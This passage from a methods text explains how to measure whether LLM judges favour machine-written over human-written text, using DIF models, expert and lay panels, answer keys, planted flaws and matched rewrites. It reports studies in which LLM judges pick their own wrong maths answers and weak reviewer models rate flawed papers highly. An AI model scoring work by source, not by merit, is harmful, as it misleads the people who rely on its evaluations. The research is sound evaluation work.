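DIF methods get round this by assuming that some or most items are fair. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning* why the methods need this assumption. If we raise one group's estimated quality and lower its estimated bias on every item by the same amount, the model predicts exactly the same responses, so no amount of data can show which estimates are right. In their example, three of five items are fair and the other two favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. An analyst who mistakes the item with the 0.8 bias for a fair one will overestimate the group's quality by 0.8 logits and conclude that the three fair items are biased against it by 0.8.

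If nobody knows which items are fair, one option is to choose the solution with the smallest sum of absolute item biases. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that this works when more than half of the items are fair, provided all items respond equally sharply to ability. A fair majority is a reasonable assumption for an exam whose questions specialists have already reviewed.

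Assuming that the median bias is zero is much less reasonable for a judge that reads a whole essay and then scores every criterion. If such a judge favours machine text by 0.5 logits on grammar, organisation and style but is fair on argument and originality, the method will report no bias on the first three criteria and a bias against machine text on the other two. If the judge has the same bias on all five criteria, the method will mistake it for a difference in quality, as happens when we match texts on their total score.

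We can still compare criteria. Wherever we put the zero, this judge is 0.5 logits more generous to machine text on grammar than on argument. A researcher can use this difference to decide which criteria to inspect, but not to determine which of them is fair.

### Expert and general readers

We could agree to treat human readers as the standard, but we would have to decide which readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers who had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing, imitated 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

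The odds ratios below compare the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the ratio is (p / (1 − p))². This makes preferences look stronger than they are, so the table also gives p.

| Writing quality | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned AI | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

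For the second row, the experimenters further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups then preferred the AI excerpts, general readers by a wider margin.

Both groups judged the same pool of texts, so the texts' quality cannot explain why their verdicts differed. General readers favoured AI text more than MFA-trained readers did, by about 1.3 logits (log-odds units) when the AI was only prompted and about 0.5 when it was fine-tuned, so no fixed correction would turn one group's verdicts into the other's. General readers hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of .08 for prompted text, where 0 is chance, against .41 for the MFA group), but noise can only pull a preference towards 50 per cent, not past it.

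The MFA-trained readers may not be a neutral standard either, because they also wrote the human excerpts, though none judged their own. Their shared training may have taught them to reward one another's habits, much as LLM judges may reward the habits of other models. Even so, they slightly preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing.

The two groups also seem to have meant different things by quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the reasons that the experts and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers often praised text for flowing well or being easy to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and what a character notices. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace was known for writing long sentences.

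Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found similar groups with a different method. They modelled the preferences of 101 readers in five existing datasets using 17 features of the text, then clustered the readers by which features mattered most to them, without using information about who was an expert. One cluster was mainly lay readers, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, and the other was mainly experts, whose choices depended more on variety of themes, sentence rhythm and shifts of emotion.

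Readers preferred the AI text 58 per cent of the time in one dataset, where business students compared a small model with average writers, and 2 per cent in another, where literary experts compared models with stories from *The New Yorker*. That range exaggerates the disagreement between readers, because the texts differed too. The clusters may also partly reflect the texts, since readers in the same dataset judged the same stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, because both groups read excerpts from the same pool.

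### Readers who suspect or know the source

A panel's guesses about who wrote a text may bias its ratings. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), five admissions officers at an American public policy programme each read up to 100 application essays. A commercial detector had classed half of the essays as AI-written. The officers rated each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written, each on a six-point scale.

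For each step towards "very likely AI" on the suspicion scale, the quality rating was 0.131 points lower. After adjustment for an automated measure of quality, the detector's verdict, the officer and the applicant's background, the difference was 0.109 points per step (standard error 0.047), or about 0.55 points from one end of the scale to the other. The detector's verdict made almost no difference once the model included the officers' suspicions.

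This does not prove that suspicion lowered the ratings. An officer may first dislike an essay and then conclude that a machine wrote it. The automated measure of quality is a weak control, because Isley and colleagues chose its weights to predict the same officers' ratings. The programme also banned AI, so some officers may have been punishing a breach of the rules.

Telling readers the source avoids the first of these problems, because the experimenter decides what they believe. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, people's choices shifted towards whichever version of Queneau's stories carried the human label. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), whom Isley and colleagues cite, call the effect a disclosure penalty and describe it as persistent. Such experiments measure how far a label moves the scores, which is one component of a panel's bias, but not how readers respond to machine style in unlabelled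 text.

Learning the source of a text can also change people's idea of good writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the expert writers after telling them that some of the excerpts they had preferred came from AI. One worried about having rewarded readability over originality. Others concluded that writing is valuable for the effort and intention behind it, which a blind comparison of texts can't measure.

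### Tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics, an answer key can replace the panel and, unlike the methods above, can reveal a constant bias. Researchers could pair a human solution with a machine solution so that exactly one is correct. If a judge chooses the machine solution 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 30 per cent of the time when it is wrong, the log-odds of choosing it are 2.20 and −0.85. These would be equal and opposite for a judge with no preference between the sources, so their average, 0.67, measures how strongly this judge favours machine solutions.

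*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used answer keys and code tests to study whether LLM judges favour their own work. When only one of two maths solutions was correct and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, it was right 97 per cent of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time.

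A judge that cannot solve a problem may fail to recognise any wrong solution, not just its own, so this apparent favouritism may not be real. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout had favoured its own wrong answers 35 per cent of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it favoured another model's wrong answers. When they repeated several earlier experiments, only 51 per cent of the findings remained statistically significant.

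Neither study included human answers. A comparison of human and machine solutions would need wrong answers that are equally hard to spot, and a fluent machine error may be harder to spot than a person's slip. More importantly, an answer key covers only correctness, so a judge who is fair about which proof is valid could still overrate machine prose in an essay.

### Flaws of known size

For essays, researchers can create a known difference in quality by damaging a copy of a text, then score both versions. Suppose they copy 100 human-written and 100 machine-written essays and add contradictions that specialists agree should lower each copy's score by one point. The judge's average scores might be as follows.

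| Source | Original | Flawed copy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Machine-written | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

Write the judge's score for a text of quality q as a + bq, where a is the starting level for its source and b is the judge's sensitivity. The drop is

(a + bq) − (a + b(q − 1)) = b.

The drop gives the sensitivity, 0.7 for both sources, but the starting level cancels out. Two very different explanations therefore fit all four averages:

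- **The judge is biased.** Both sources have an average quality of 4.0. The starting level is 0.8 for human text and 2.0 for machine text, so the judge gives machine text an undeserved 1.2 points.
- **The judge is fair.** The starting level is 0.8 for both sources. Human-written essays have an average quality of 4.0 and machine-written ones 5.71.

Planting more flaws, or larger ones, would not help us choose between them.

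The design does detect unequal sensitivity. If the drop were 0.7 points for human essays but 0.35 for machine essays, the judge would be penalizing flaws in machine prose half as much, and the advantage it gives machine text would grow by 0.35 points with every point of lost quality. The test is fairly precise because each essay serves as its own comparison. If the drops for individual essays have a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin of error for the difference between the sources is about 0.17 points.

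Knowing the sensitivity also improves a DIF analysis, because the sensitivity no longer has to be estimated from noisy panel scores. The judge's DIF would be 1.2 − 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.99 points, close to the 0.98 that the correction for unreliability gave. The 0.3 still comes from the panel's scores and includes any bias in them.

Equal drops in score are reassuring only if they are large enough. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 machine-learning papers and had two older open models review them. The reviews identified 12.1 per cent of the errors, or 22.2 per cent when the prompt told the models to cross-check claims. Without access to figures, both models gave papers an average of 7.0 to 7.2 out of 10, whether the human reviewers' average was 3.4 or 6.8. A judge like this could pass a test of equal sensitivity by ignoring flaws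 in both human and machine outputs.

Newer judges do better, but the results depend on which model plants the flaws. In *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna detected 41 per cent of the maths answers damaged by Qwen 3.8 Max and 55 per cent of those damaged by Kimi K3. Hassell and colleagues warn that such tests measure a judge's sensitivity, not necessarily whether its verdicts are correct.

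A flaw may also be easier to notice in one source than in the other. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that human raters checked 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into papers and found that 34 per cent did not fit the neighbouring sentences. A model's insertion could stand out more in a person's prose than in another model's, so the same contradiction would lower the rating of the person's text more. Deleting a paragraph or reversing a number would reduce this problem because it adds no new prose.

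### Matched rewrites

Researchers can try to keep quality the same and change only the style, instead of changing quality by a known amount. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes such a test, on the principle that a robust judge should give a paraphrase the same score as the original.

To compare sources, models would rewrite human texts and people would rewrite machine texts. If the judge's score rises by 0.5 points when a model rewrites a human text and falls by 0.3 when a person rewrites a machine text, then rewriting itself adds 0.1 points and machine wording adds 0.4. This assumes that rewriting has the same effect whoever does it.

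The weakness of this design is that the 0.4-point difference may reflect a real difference in quality. A rewrite can keep every fact and argument and still make them clearer, so we are left with the original question of how to tell whether two texts are equally good. The design works best when the score should not depend on wording, as with a mark for historical accuracy. Then any change in the score is an error, provided that someone has checked the facts in both versions.

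### Blind comparison by experts

Experts can check facts, recognise weak arguments and notice omissions that general readers miss. But they may recognise machine prose even when the source is hidden. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of many experiments, reports that people on average do no better than chance at telling AI content from human content, but ability varies widely. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that these users detect AI text accurately, even after attempts to disguise it. The admissions officers were in between. Given an AI essay and a human essay, they would rate the AI essay as more likely to be AI about 70 per cent of the time.

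Raters on a blind panel can also learn to recognize AI text over time. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers tried to identify the AI text in each pair, and those who got immediate feedback learned to do it. Researchers should therefore not reveal sources during scoring. When scoring ends, they should ask raters to guess each source, and check whether the preference is the same among raters who guess no better than chance.

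This check is imperfect because raters who cannot recognise machine text may be less attentive readers, so their preferences could differ for reasons unrelated to bias. Even a perfectly blind panel's judgments depend on its tastes. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment also saw no labels, yet they reached the opposite verdict from the MFA-trained readers on prompted AI text.

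### Several standards side by side

Since each standard has a different weakness, researchers can report the result under each of them. For a set of essays, the standards might be a blind expert panel, a panel of ordinary readers, a count of factual errors and how far scores drop when flaws are planted. A judge that favours machine text by every standard is more suspect than one that favours it by only one. But the standards can share a bias, so the true value may lie outside the range of results. Researchers should also choose the standards in advance, or they could report only the convenient ones.

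An evaluator can test the conclusion by working out how biased the standard would have to be to overturn it. In the running example, B_J = 0.9 + B_P, so the judge is fair only if the panel undervalues machine text by 0.9 points. The admissions officers' ratings give a rough idea of whether suspicion could cause a bias that large. The officers rated essays they were sure were human about 0.55 points higher than essays they were sure were AI, also on a six-point scale. They were often unsure or wrong, so the average penalty for AI-written essays must have been smaller. If the panel in the example behaved similarly, suspicion alone would not explain the 0.9 points, though a dislike of machine style might add to the bias.

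Limits on the panel's bias can be used to calculate limits on the true quality difference and on the judge's bias. If the panel's bias is between −0.4 and 0.2 points, machine-written texts are truly better by 0.1 to 0.7 points, and the judge overrates them by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Setting the limits on the panel's bias requires judgement, but readers can see them and substitute their own.

### When preference is what the score should measure

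For some uses, readers' preference is the construct, so no further standard is necessary. A publisher that wants to know which of two thrillers will please its customers does not need to know which is better by any other measure. Chakrabarty and colleagues use preferences this way when they offer readers' choices as evidence of how copying affects the market for the original work, which is one factor in American copyright law. If the construct is the preference of the population from which the panel is drawn, the panel's bias is zero by definition. The true lead in the running example is then 0.3 points, and the judge overrates machine text by 0.9.

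This reply is sound, but it makes the choice of readers part of the definition of equal quality. A score for general readers cannot replace a score for literary editors, and the panel has to be a fair sample of the chosen readers. If customers will know that a machine wrote the book, a blind test measures the wrong preference. A preference between 450-word excerpts also may not hold for a whole novel.

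The reply fails when a score is supposed to represent something readers cannot see. Patients may prefer a wrong medical answer, and reviewers of the machine-written research papers could not tell that the results were invented. In admissions, even the true quality of the text may be the wrong construct to measure. Isley and colleagues point out that AI can improve an essay while weakening its connection to the applicant's unaided writing ability. If an admissions office wants to measure that ability, two equally good essays from different sources should not get the same score.
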